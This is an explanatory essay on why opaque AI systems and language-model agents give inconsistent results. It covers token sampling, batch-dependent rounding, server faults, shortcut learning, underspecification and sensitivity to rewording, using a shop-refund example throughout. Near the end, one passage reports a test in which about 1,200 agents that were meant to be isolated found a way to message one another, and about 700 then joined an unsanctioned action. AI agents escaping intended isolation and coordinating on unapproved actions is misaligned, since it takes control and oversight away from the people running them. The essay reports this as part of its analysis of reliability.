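# Opaque AI decision systems and the problem of guaranteeing consistent behaviour

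## What are opacity and consistent behaviour?

Many organisations now use artificial intelligence systems to make decisions that their staff used to make, such as whether to approve a loan, which scan a radiologist should look at first, or whether to refund a customer. Most of these systems learned their behaviour from examples, so nobody wrote down the rules they use. A system is opaque when people cannot follow the path from its input to its output well enough to explain or predict the result. People who know why a system reached a decision can often tell when it will reach the same one again. Without that knowledge they have to guess, which makes it hard to judge how strongly a good decision today suggests good decisions tomorrow.

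Engineers use "consistency" narrowly, to mean that a system delivers the same quality of result when the same request is repeated under the same conditions. People who ask for "consistent behaviour" usually also expect a sensible answer when a customer phrases the request differently or when the supplier updates the software. A system can meet one of these expectations and fail another.

### One refund request, step by step

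An assistant that decides refund requests for an online shop has a close counterpart in research. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop with 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders and a written policy, and gives language models 15 software tools for looking up and changing orders. One simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and, from the same order, exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, and if she can have only one, she wants whichever saves her more. The return is worth $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the only correct outcome is to return the bottle and exchange nothing.

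A language model is a program that computes how a text is likely to continue. When the request arrives, software splits the customer's message and the shop's policy and instructions into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The model turns every token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The arithmetic uses weights, which are numbers adjusted during training that stay the same from one request to the next. The intermediate results for this request are called activations, and they are not kept afterwards unless somebody records them.

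The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. A token with score zᵢ gets the probability pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where the temperature T controls how much the highest scores dominate. For example, "return" might get 0.7 and "exchange" 0.2. The software can draw a token at random according to these probabilities, or it can always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding or "temperature 0". *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) used this setting to get reproducible answers. The chosen token is added to the text and the whole computation runs again for the next one, so every later choice depends on the earlier ones.

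A language model produces text, so it needs other software to move money. When the model writes a command to a tool, with an order number, an item number and a payment method, ordinary software around the model executes the command and updates the shop's database. The software then adds the tool's reply to the text. A language model that acts through tools over several steps in this way is called an agent. The refund assistant may look up the order, compare the two savings, ask the customer to confirm and only then issue the return.

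### Why a full list of weights does not give the rule

In a conventional program, the refund rule would be a line of code that allows a return if the order has arrived and nobody has returned or exchanged anything from it. Anyone who can read that line can say what the program will do with next week's orders.

Very small networks are almost as readable. A perceptron, the ancestor of today's networks, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. For example, one input could be 1 if the order has arrived, with a weight of +1, and the other could be 1 if the order has already had a return or exchange, with a weight of −1. If the threshold is 0.5, a reader can see from these three numbers that the output is 1 only for an order that has arrived and has had no earlier return or exchange.

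Language models use similar arithmetic, but with billions of weights. The models that Sheng and Lu tested have 7 to 9 billion, which is small by current standards, yet a person reading one weight a second would need about 250 years to get through 8 billion. Interpreting the weights is a bigger obstacle than the time needed to read them. No single input to the network stands for "already returned". The network has to compute that from the tokens, and what any one weight contributes depends on the other weights and on the request. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) grants that someone with the weights and the input could trace each neuron's response to reach the network's answer. But she adds that in all but the smallest networks, it would still be hard to predict the answer without tracing each step, or to say how much each neuron contributed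 to it. Researchers disagree about how much of the learned rule they can recover with more sophisticated methods.

### Where the opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguished three sources of opacity, each with a different remedy. Some systems are opaque because a company or a government keeps them secret, an obstacle that disclosure would remove. The shop, for example, may rent its model from a firm that shows nobody the weights. Sheng and Lu could study only models with public weights, because their measurements need access to the network's internals. Other systems are open to inspection, but the people they affect lack the training to read them. A customer would learn little from the assistant's source code, but an expert could help her.

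Burrell's remaining source of opacity remains even when everything about a system is disclosed to the best experts. Learned models are very large, and the optimisation that produces them works over a huge number of variables at once, without favouring steps that a person would recognise as reasons. Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of training and considers only the opacity that skilled people still face when they have full access.

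She then distinguishes three kinds of knowledge such people might have. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a single run, on particular hardware with particular data. Having one kind does not guarantee the others. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to compute, but a team found errors in the code only by comparing the packages' results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data, and reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal that this had happened.

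The engineers behind the refund assistant know the algorithm that trained the network, and they can read the code that does the multiplications. With good logs, they also know the exact text, model version, machine and every token from Monday's run. They do not know the algorithm that training produced, by which this request led to a return and a slightly different one might not. Knowing that algorithm would help most in predicting Tuesday's decision. Creel makes a related objection to definitions of transparency that require only that a person could step through the calculation for one input. A few paths through a system may be easy to follow while the rest are not, so someone who traces an easy one has been lucky in the input they were given.

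### Five ways for a good output to recur

Suppose the assistant handles the water-bottle request correctly on Monday. Saying that it will "do it again" can mean at least five things. In the table, a run is one execution of the system on one request, and a copy is a separately running installation of the same trained model.

| The good output recurs when… | What changes | How the assistant could fail here and pass elsewhere |
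|---|---|---|
| the same request comes again | only the run | On the third try it exchanges the chair instead of returning the bottle |
| the customer rewords the request | the wording; the right answer stays the same | It accepts "I want to return this" and refuses "can you take this back?" |
| a new but similar request arrives | the facts of the case | It handles the bottle well, then allows a second return from another customer's order |
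| the request goes to another copy | the installation | A copy at a different hosting company picks the exchange |
| the request goes to a later version | the model | An update that does better on average gets this request wrong |

Consistency across repeated attempts is the easiest kind to measure. Yao and colleagues defined pass^k as the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. For a task with c successes in n recorded attempts, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. On the shop tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded on a single attempt about 61% of the time and on all eight attempts about 25% of the time.

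An agent that always solved the same 61% of tasks would still score 61% if all eight attempts at a task had to succeed, while one with a 61% chance on every task would score about 2%. GPT-4o scored between the two, so it was fairly reliable on some requests and close to random on others, and the average success rate does not show which were which. The simulated customer's wording also varied between attempts, so pass^k here reflects the effects of both repetition and rewording.

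Newer models have long since passed that score, but their performance is still uneven. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general-assistant tasks and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times and also tried five paraphrases of it. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time, and the latest models were not reliably more consistent across both sets of tasks. The researchers also tested robustness, the ability to keep up performance when the surroundings or the wording change but the right answer does not. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed data formats, but many still had trouble with paraphrases. A shop that tested its assistant only against broken tools would therefore have learned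 little about how it handles customers who phrase their requests differently.

Switching to another copy of the same trained model can change its behaviour, because the companies that host models may store the weights at lower precision to save money, or modify them in other ways. In the summer of 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, examined 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve a model, for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven of them produced a different distribution of outputs from the weights that Meta had released. A different distribution is not necessarily worse, but *Token Arena* (2026) found that scores on a mathematics competition differed by up to 9.5 points across 19 endpoints for the open model gpt-oss-120B.

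A model's behaviour can also change over time. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the Kimi K2 model was fully stable at its maker's endpoint, while nearly every check of another company's endpoint detected a change. For similar reasons, Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that identifying what a customer is using requires the provider, settings and date as well as the model's name. They work for a company that routes requests between providers, and they measured things like speed and price but not answer quality.

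A new version changes the model itself. Sheng and Lu study "negative flips", questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In one example, a teacher has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students in each class who each pay $15. The older Qwen model correctly calculated the weekly total as $7,425. Its successor gave $2,925, the result of counting the five weekday classes once instead of five times. In five updates tested on short programming problems, the old versions each solved between 121 and 296 problems, and the new versions each failed 17 to 40 of those. The models were small and ran without an extended reasoning phase, so the rates may not apply to the largest systems. But whatever the model's size, the shop cannot tell from an improved average which of last month's good decisions the new version would still make.

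### Deterministic, consistent, correct, predictable

Determinism, consistency and correctness are different properties, although people often use the words as if one implied the next. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input in the same state. Greedy decoding aims for this, but hardware and server load can change the output in practice. A consistent system may vary its wording as long as the quality of the result stays the same. In a shop, a correct decision is the one the shop's policy requires, and even a good test can miss part of what the policy requires. τ-bench mainly checks whether the database ends up in the right state, so an agent that processed a return without asking the customer to confirm could pass while breaking the policy.

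An agent can be consistent without being correct under the formula that Rabanser and colleagues use. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds on all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails on all five, while one that succeeds on four scores only 0.36. A refund assistant that counts the return period from the day of the order, when the policy counts it from delivery, will turn away the same customers every time and score 1 for consistency.

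Language models do make errors of this kind, and these may be harder to eliminate than others. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen and Llama models factual questions and compared each greedy answer with 15 randomly sampled ones. They counted an error as "self-consistent" when all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. As the models grew from a few billion weights to about 70 billion, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Asking a model the same question several times and distrusting answers that disagree, a standard way to catch mistakes, detected self-consistent errors about as well as chance. Asking another model is more promising, because a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model had made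 a self-consistent error.

Finally, predictability is a relation between a system and the people who deal with it. (Rabanser and colleagues use the word to mean that an agent's stated confidence matches its success.) The assistant with the wrong return period is predictable to an employee who has noticed the mistake. A deterministic system, however, can be unpredictable to everyone. Cryptographic hash functions, which turn any text into a short string of digits, are an extreme case. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives an entirely different one, and nobody can tell what it will be without running the function. Creel accepts that some computations have no shortcut even in principle. The shop could run a deterministic assistant on a request in advance to see the answer, but it can't do this for requests that customers haven't written yet.

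## Why does the same request get different answers?

Suppose the shop sends the water-bottle request to its assistant five times, word for word, and gets four returns and one exchange. Nobody changed the weights or the policy between runs. The variation can come from the way the software picks tokens, the arithmetic that produces the scores, the servers that run it, or the tools the assistant uses. Engineers can remove some of these causes, though usually with a trade-off.

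### Random choice of tokens

The most obvious cause is that the software deliberately draws tokens at random, according to their probabilities. If "return" has a probability of 0.7 and "exchange" 0.2 at the point where the answers diverge, the assistant will start writing an exchange in about one run out of five, even though nothing has gone wrong.

A lower temperature makes this rarer. Dividing every score by T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so they add up to one. Suppose the probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.7, 0.2 and, for a third token, 0.1. At temperature 0.5 they become 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, or about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 after rescaling. The exchange now comes up in about 7% of runs. At temperature 0 it should never come up.

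The shop may not be able to set the temperature to 0. Rabanser and colleagues tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and found that the providers of these models do not let users set the temperature. They add that an agent may need a temperature above 0 to reach its best accuracy. Even at temperature 0, the answers often differ.

### Rounding, and a sum that depends on its order

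Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and separately records how large the number is. This lets them handle very large and very small numbers, but they have to round after almost every step.

A computer that keeps three significant digits can get different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4, depending on the order. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

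Real chips keep more digits, so the discrepancies are smaller, but they do not disappear. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which includes a test with eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different results, all extremely close to zero. A language model adds up far longer lists of numbers in every layer.

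An error of this size matters only when two tokens have almost the same score. Greedy decoding then picks whichever token the rounding puts ahead. From there the model is continuing a different text, so one near-tie early in an answer can change everything after it.

### Other customers' requests change the order

Rounding alone does not explain why the order of addition would change between two identical requests. For language models, Thinking Machines mostly rejects the common explanation that graphics chips run many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. A model's normal computation of the next token usually contains no step that adds numbers this way, and when a graphics chip multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit.

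The order changes because servers process several customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The software divides the work in whatever way is fastest for that size. In a large batch, each of the chip's processing cores can add up one sum from beginning to end. In a small batch this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a sum between several cores and then combine their partial results. In the example above, a busy server might add 1,000 and 4 and then the other 4, while a quiet one might add the two 4s first and then add 1,000.

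For the operator, such a server is deterministic, because the same batch always gives the same results. A customer sees only their own request and cannot control who else is using the server. If the shop sends the water-bottle request at noon and again at midnight, the server processes it in two different batches, so the answers can differ.

A computation is batch-invariant if the result for one request does not depend on how many others the server processes at the same time. Thinking Machines achieved this by rewriting the three kinds of operation in a language model that add up long lists of numbers, so that each adds in the same order for every batch size. Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, needed an extra change because servers often process a long text in pieces, and the order of addition must not depend on where they cut it.

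The company tested the result by sending a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. With the usual software, it received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to and including Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With the batch-invariant software, all 1,000 answers were identical.

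The batch-invariant software was slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model on one graphics chip, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after the engineers improved the attention step. They had done little to optimise their code, so a mature version may reduce the remaining slowdown of about 60%.

The Feynman test counted distinct texts, even when the differences between them didn't matter. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of the birthplace are correct, and a system that varied only in this way would still be consistent in the sense used here. But rounding can also affect whether an answer is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of graphics chips or the chip version can significantly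 change a model's responses. Reasoning models are especially sensitive because a small rounding difference in the first few tokens can change the long chain of reasoning that follows and lead to a different answer.

### Faults on some of the servers

Sometimes the variation comes from a mistake by the company that runs the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models' answers worse for some users in August and early September 2025.

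The first fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29 a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers greatly increased the number of misdirected requests, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misdirected.

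These errors gave some users a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, because the routing was "sticky". After one request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. A shop that sent its test request five times in a row could have reached a healthy server every time and concluded that the assistant was reliable, while some of its customers were getting worse answers.

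Another fault occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. A third came from a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault's effects even changed when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

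Anthropic admits its own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited what its engineers could see of the conversations that went wrong. The company has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use, which would have helped catch the routing error.

### Small differences over many steps

An agent has more chances to go wrong than a model that writes one answer. The refund assistant takes several steps to handle one request, and each step depends on the text so far. If each of 20 steps independently succeeds with probability 0.98, all 20 succeed with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. Real steps are rarely independent, because an agent may correct an earlier mistake or build on it and make things worse.

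Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. They ran agents several times on each task in OSWorld, a set of tasks performed on a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard. For three smaller models, they removed the random choice of tokens and used batch-invariant software. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Giving each agent a fixed plan to follow in every run did not consistently improve on ordinary random sampling.

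Even with these controls, UI-TARS solved 29.0% of tasks in an average run but only 20.5% in all three runs. The two figures would have been equal if everything had been deterministic, so something other than the choice of tokens must still have varied. The computer that an agent operates can also differ slightly between runs. With cosmetic changes to the computer, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every time fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. Kimi 2.5's results hardly changed, although they were already inconsistent without these changes.

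Unclear instructions are another cause. If a request allows several reasonable readings, an agent may follow a different one each time, and only some will match what the person wanted. Rewriting the instructions to spell out what counted as success raised the share of tasks that a GPT-5 agent solved in all three runs from 45.4% to 57.6%. The researchers based the rewrites on the grading scripts, so ordinary users probably couldn't write such precise instructions. Still, the shop could reduce some of the variation in its refunds by making its policy clearer, without changing the model.

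### Two agents with the same average

Suppose agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task, and each attempt is independent of the others. Both have an average success rate of 80%.

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds every time. The table compares both with the outcome-consistency score, which is (2p − 1)² averaged over all tasks.

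| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pass@5 | 0.80 | over 0.99 |
| Pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Agent B almost always succeeds at least once in five attempts, because the chance of failing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. The chance that it succeeds in all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Repeating a task doesn't change Agent A's result, so it scores the same on all three success measures and has a perfect consistency score.

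Which agent is better depends on the work. Agent B is more useful to a programmer who can test five suggestions and keep the one that works. Agent A is better for a shop that has to act on the first answer, because staff could find out which kinds of request always fail and handle those themselves, whereas any request to agent B could go wrong.

A consistency score based on only a few runs also tends to make an erratic agent look a little steadier than it is. Agent B will succeed in all five runs on about a third of its tasks, and those tasks count as perfectly consistent. Its measured score over five runs would average 0.36 + 4 × 0.8 × 0.2/5, or about 0.49, compared with its true score of 0.36.

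Real agents show a large gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran a GPT-5-based agent ten times on each OSWorld task. It solved about 78% of tasks at least once, but only about 36% all ten times.

### Two years of progress

The broadest study of this kind, by Rabanser and colleagues, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Besides the airline tasks, they used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They set the temperature to 0 where the provider allowed it, so for those models the variation between runs came from sources other than the random choice of tokens. To test robustness, they made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

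The overall reliability score is the average of three parts. The first is consistency in the outcome, the sequence of actions and the resources used. The second is robustness to rewording, tool failures and changes of format. The third is how well the agent's stated confidence matched its results. Over 24 months of new models, the score improved only slightly, even though the models became much more accurate. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

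Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but carry them out in a different order. A shop can ignore the order if it only cares whether the refund is right, but not if it has to audit the steps. On GAIA, agents also used very different amounts of computation for the same task.

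In recent models, an agent's stated confidence is closer on average to its real success rate. But a shop that wants to send doubtful cases to its staff needs the assistant to be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. This ability improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. The newest models broke rules less often. On the airline tasks, the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund.

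Faulty tests do not seem to explain the low consistency. Another team had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. They found that removing the faulty tasks raised the agents' accuracy and made their confidence look better judged, but did not reliably make them more consistent or robust.

The researchers also argue that reliability needs to be measured separately, despite the objection that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway. They accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but current agents are well short of that, and developers keep writing harder tests. At any accuracy below 100%, two agents can differ as much as A and B do.

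Their study has several limits, most of which they point out. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the team used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each. A language model judged the safety violations and could make mistakes. Choosing and combining the measures is partly subjective, so how small the improvement looks depends on the weights in the average. Many agents may work best at a higher temperature, so the results at temperature 0 may make them look more reliable than they would be in use. I would rely more on the low consistency of individual models, which both benchmarks show, than on the exact slope of the overall trend.

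### Newer models, repeated

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, repeated tasks with more recent models. They first ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 long professional tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, leaving out runs that failed because of crashed servers or similar problems. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. With only one run per task, any of the 24 could have counted as a success.

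Most tasks gave nearly the same score in every run, and the variation was concentrated in a minority. It was hard to say how large that minority was, because a measurement of consistency can itself change when repeated. In the first set of runs, 25.3% of the 87 tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail. When the team repeated 50 of those tasks with the same settings, 46.0% did.

The team examined five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. The first recorded runs included 180 passes, but in 68 of these cases the same agent failed the same task at least once in five runs. Opus 5.5 varied less than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench but more on Agents' Last Exam. This fits the uneven progress that Rabanser and colleagues found in earlier models.

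### When copies influence one another

The calculation for agent B assumes that each attempt is independent, which may not hold if copies of the agent can communicate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined a July 2026 test in which OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those later joined the same unsanctioned action.

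About 58% of the agents joined (700 of 1,200), but that is not the chance that a single agent working alone would join. The agents read one another's messages, so one agent's decision could affect hundreds of others. They also came from several models, and the 700 were the vast majority of those active on the message board at the time. The 58% would estimate the chance of joining, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, only if these had been 1,200 independent trials of one model.

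The shop could face a milder version of this problem if its copies share notes about customers. One copy might wrongly record that the shop accepts second returns, and the others might then act on the note. Testing each copy separately would not show how likely they are to make the same mistake together.

### Should the shop force a single answer?

Some variation is useful. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a brainstorming tool would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time. For refunds, variation can reveal which decisions are close. Suppose the token "return" decides the outcome, and its probability is 0.98 for one request and 0.51 for another. With greedy decoding and batch-invariant software, the assistant grants both returns every time, so the two decisions look equally secure. If the shop sampled each request 20 times at temperature 1, it would see about 20 returns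 for the first and about 10 for the second, and could ask an employee to review the second.

Companies should not test an agent's consistency on their customers. If an agent approves three of five identical refund requests and denies two, in an example from Rabanser and colleagues, the company risks damage to its reputation and possibly a lawsuit. Deterministic software also makes faults easier to find, because engineers can repeat a failed request and see the same failure. Anthropic could not reproduce its third fault on Sonnet 4, and undid the change there as a precaution.

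The shop can combine the two approaches by sampling many answers during testing, where variation does little harm, and giving customers one fixed answer. The sampling would reveal many of the close decisions, but not the errors that a model makes in every sample, which Tan and colleagues found to be common.

A fixed answer is also fixed only for one exact input. Given the 1,000 identical answers about Feynman, the same model on the same software and hardware will very likely give that answer again to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". Those answers don't show how it would answer "Who was Richard Feynman?", and the shop's next customer will almost certainly write something the assistant has never received before.

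## Why may a good answer fail to carry over to a similar case?

Suppose the shop trains its assistant further on 10,000 past refund claims and its staff's decisions on them. The policy allows a refund only if the customer has a receipt and bought the item less than 30 days ago. When those claims were made, the shop's website deleted digital receipts after 30 days, so every claim for a purchase less than 30 days old came with a receipt and every claim for an older purchase came without one.

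An assistant could match all 10,000 decisions by checking only for a receipt or by checking only the date. The two rules differ only on kinds of claim that the data did not contain.

| Claim | In the past data? | "Has a receipt" | "Is under 30 days old" | Shop's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt, 10 days old | yes | refund | refund | refund |
| No receipt, 45 days old | yes | refuse | refuse | refuse |
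| Receipt, 45 days old | no | refund | refuse | refuse |
| No receipt, 10 days old | no | refuse | refund | refuse |

Claims like those in the last two rows could start arriving at any time. The shop might decide to keep receipts for a year, or someone might return a gift that came without a receipt. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for this kind of difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it later handles.

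The past decisions cannot show which rule the assistant learned, because both rules give the same answer in every case. Another 10,000 claims from the same months would not help. Training has the same limitation, because it adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples. If the receipt rule already matches them all, no example moves the weights towards the correct rule.

### Shortcuts

The receipt rule is an example of a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail in more demanding conditions, such as real use. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use the position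 of the shapes and ignore their appearance, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

Developers usually test a network by shuffling their data and setting part of it aside. The test cases then contain the same coincidences as the training cases, so the test doesn't reveal whether the network relies on them. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scans. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, this was enough for fairly good predictions. More data does not necessarily help, because very large datasets contain such coincidences too.

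Agents can also learn shortcuts. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning, which makes attempts that earn a higher reward more likely. The researchers added a meaningless tag resembling a web index number to factual questions in the training data. When the tag later appeared on maths problems, which needed no web search, the search measure rose by 19.9 points on one set of problems and 39.2 on another. In the reverse experiment, they put code-related tags on maths problems during training, and these caused little or no extra use of code on factual questions. The training data were equally lopsided in both experiments, so this imbalance alone did not determine whether the agent learned a shortcut.

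### Same training data, different rules

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that two networks trained in the same way often have different faults, so the data and the training method do not fully determine the rule a network learns. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data.

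Researchers trained one type of image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. On ordinary test pictures, the 50 models averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones.

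The models also disagreed more about unfamiliar pictures. On ordinary pictures of 113 kinds of object, pairs of models gave different answers 24.5% of the time on average. When the same kinds of object appeared in unusual positions and settings, the rate rose to 50.9%. Larger models trained on far more pictures disagreed less, but their rate also rose, from 9.4% to 25.3%.

In a medical example closer to real use, the team produced ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease, differing only in some of their random starting weights. Their results varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on photographs from familiar types. Two of the versions gave probabilities that matched the real frequency of disease about equally well for the four familiar camera types, but differed markedly in how well they matched it for the new type.

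Underspecification can occur even in a model with only two unknown numbers. In a standard epidemic model, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each patient infects per day and D is how many days a patient stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.4 and D = 5, so both pairs fit early case counts equally well. But with the first pair, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, compared with about 15% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs that fitted the same early data but gave predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

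Fully training a leading language model 50 times would be extremely expensive, so most of this evidence comes from smaller models. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that the seed also affected individual predictions of RoBERTa-large, an older language model, but used only five seeds.

The shop cannot find the rival rules by asking one trained assistant the same question many times. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models vague task descriptions and sampled up to 25 answers for each. On average, the answers varied 2.79 times as much as those for the original descriptions. For many tasks, however, a model's answers all followed the same interpretation, so they gave no sign that the task was unclear.

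### Different decisions about the same person

Two equally accurate models may treat the same person differently. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) measured how often this can happen when predicting whether someone will commit another crime. They identified the most accurate simple scoring model for a dataset, then considered every model of the same type whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher.

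They measured ambiguity, the share of people for whom at least one of these competing models disagrees with the best one, and discrepancy, the largest share of predictions that could change if a single competitor replaced the best model. In data on 5,380 people from a study of COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in the United States, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was about 17%. Across eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

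Greater accuracy limits this problem. When a decision has only two possible outcomes, two models can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. In the COMPAS data, where the best model was wrong about 33% of the time, the limit for two models that accurate is about 66%. Two refund assistants that each make mistakes on 2% of claims can disagree on at most 4%. This guarantee applies only to claims like those the shop used to measure the error rates, so it does not cover the new kinds of claim in the table.

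The size of the effect also depends on how researchers look for competing models. Marx and colleagues searched for the models that would disagree most. When they instead fitted 1,100 models with a standard method, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that all the models in its pools agreed on nearly 70% of cases, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Most disagreements involved people whose scores were close to the cutoff between the two outcomes.

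Borderline cases could be sent to a person. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) proposes something similar for medical models, after finding that some patients' predictions depended on the random seed. But a system that relies on a shortcut can be confidently wrong, and this safeguard may miss those mistakes. For example, an assistant that checks only for a receipt would not treat a claim with a 45-day-old receipt as borderline, even if the deadline for claims had passed.

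### The same request in different words

Rewording a request changes the tokens that a model receives, and therefore the activations in every layer. The decision stays the same only if training has taught the model to treat both wordings alike. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested on airline requests often had trouble treating reworded requests alike.

*PSF-Med* (2026) measured how often medical models that answer questions about scans changed their answers when the questions were reworded without changing their clinical meaning. On the same set of questions, some models changed their answers 11 times as often as others. Even the most capable general-purpose models sometimes did so. The team used greedy decoding for the models it ran itself, so their changed answers did not come from random sampling.

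The study also found that a model can become more consistent while its answers get worse. The most broadly retrained versions of one model changed their answers least, but they scored only 40.0% on X-rays that differed from their training data, compared with 82.1% for versions with a smaller, targeted change. The researchers suspect that the broader retraining led the model to memorise patterns in the text.

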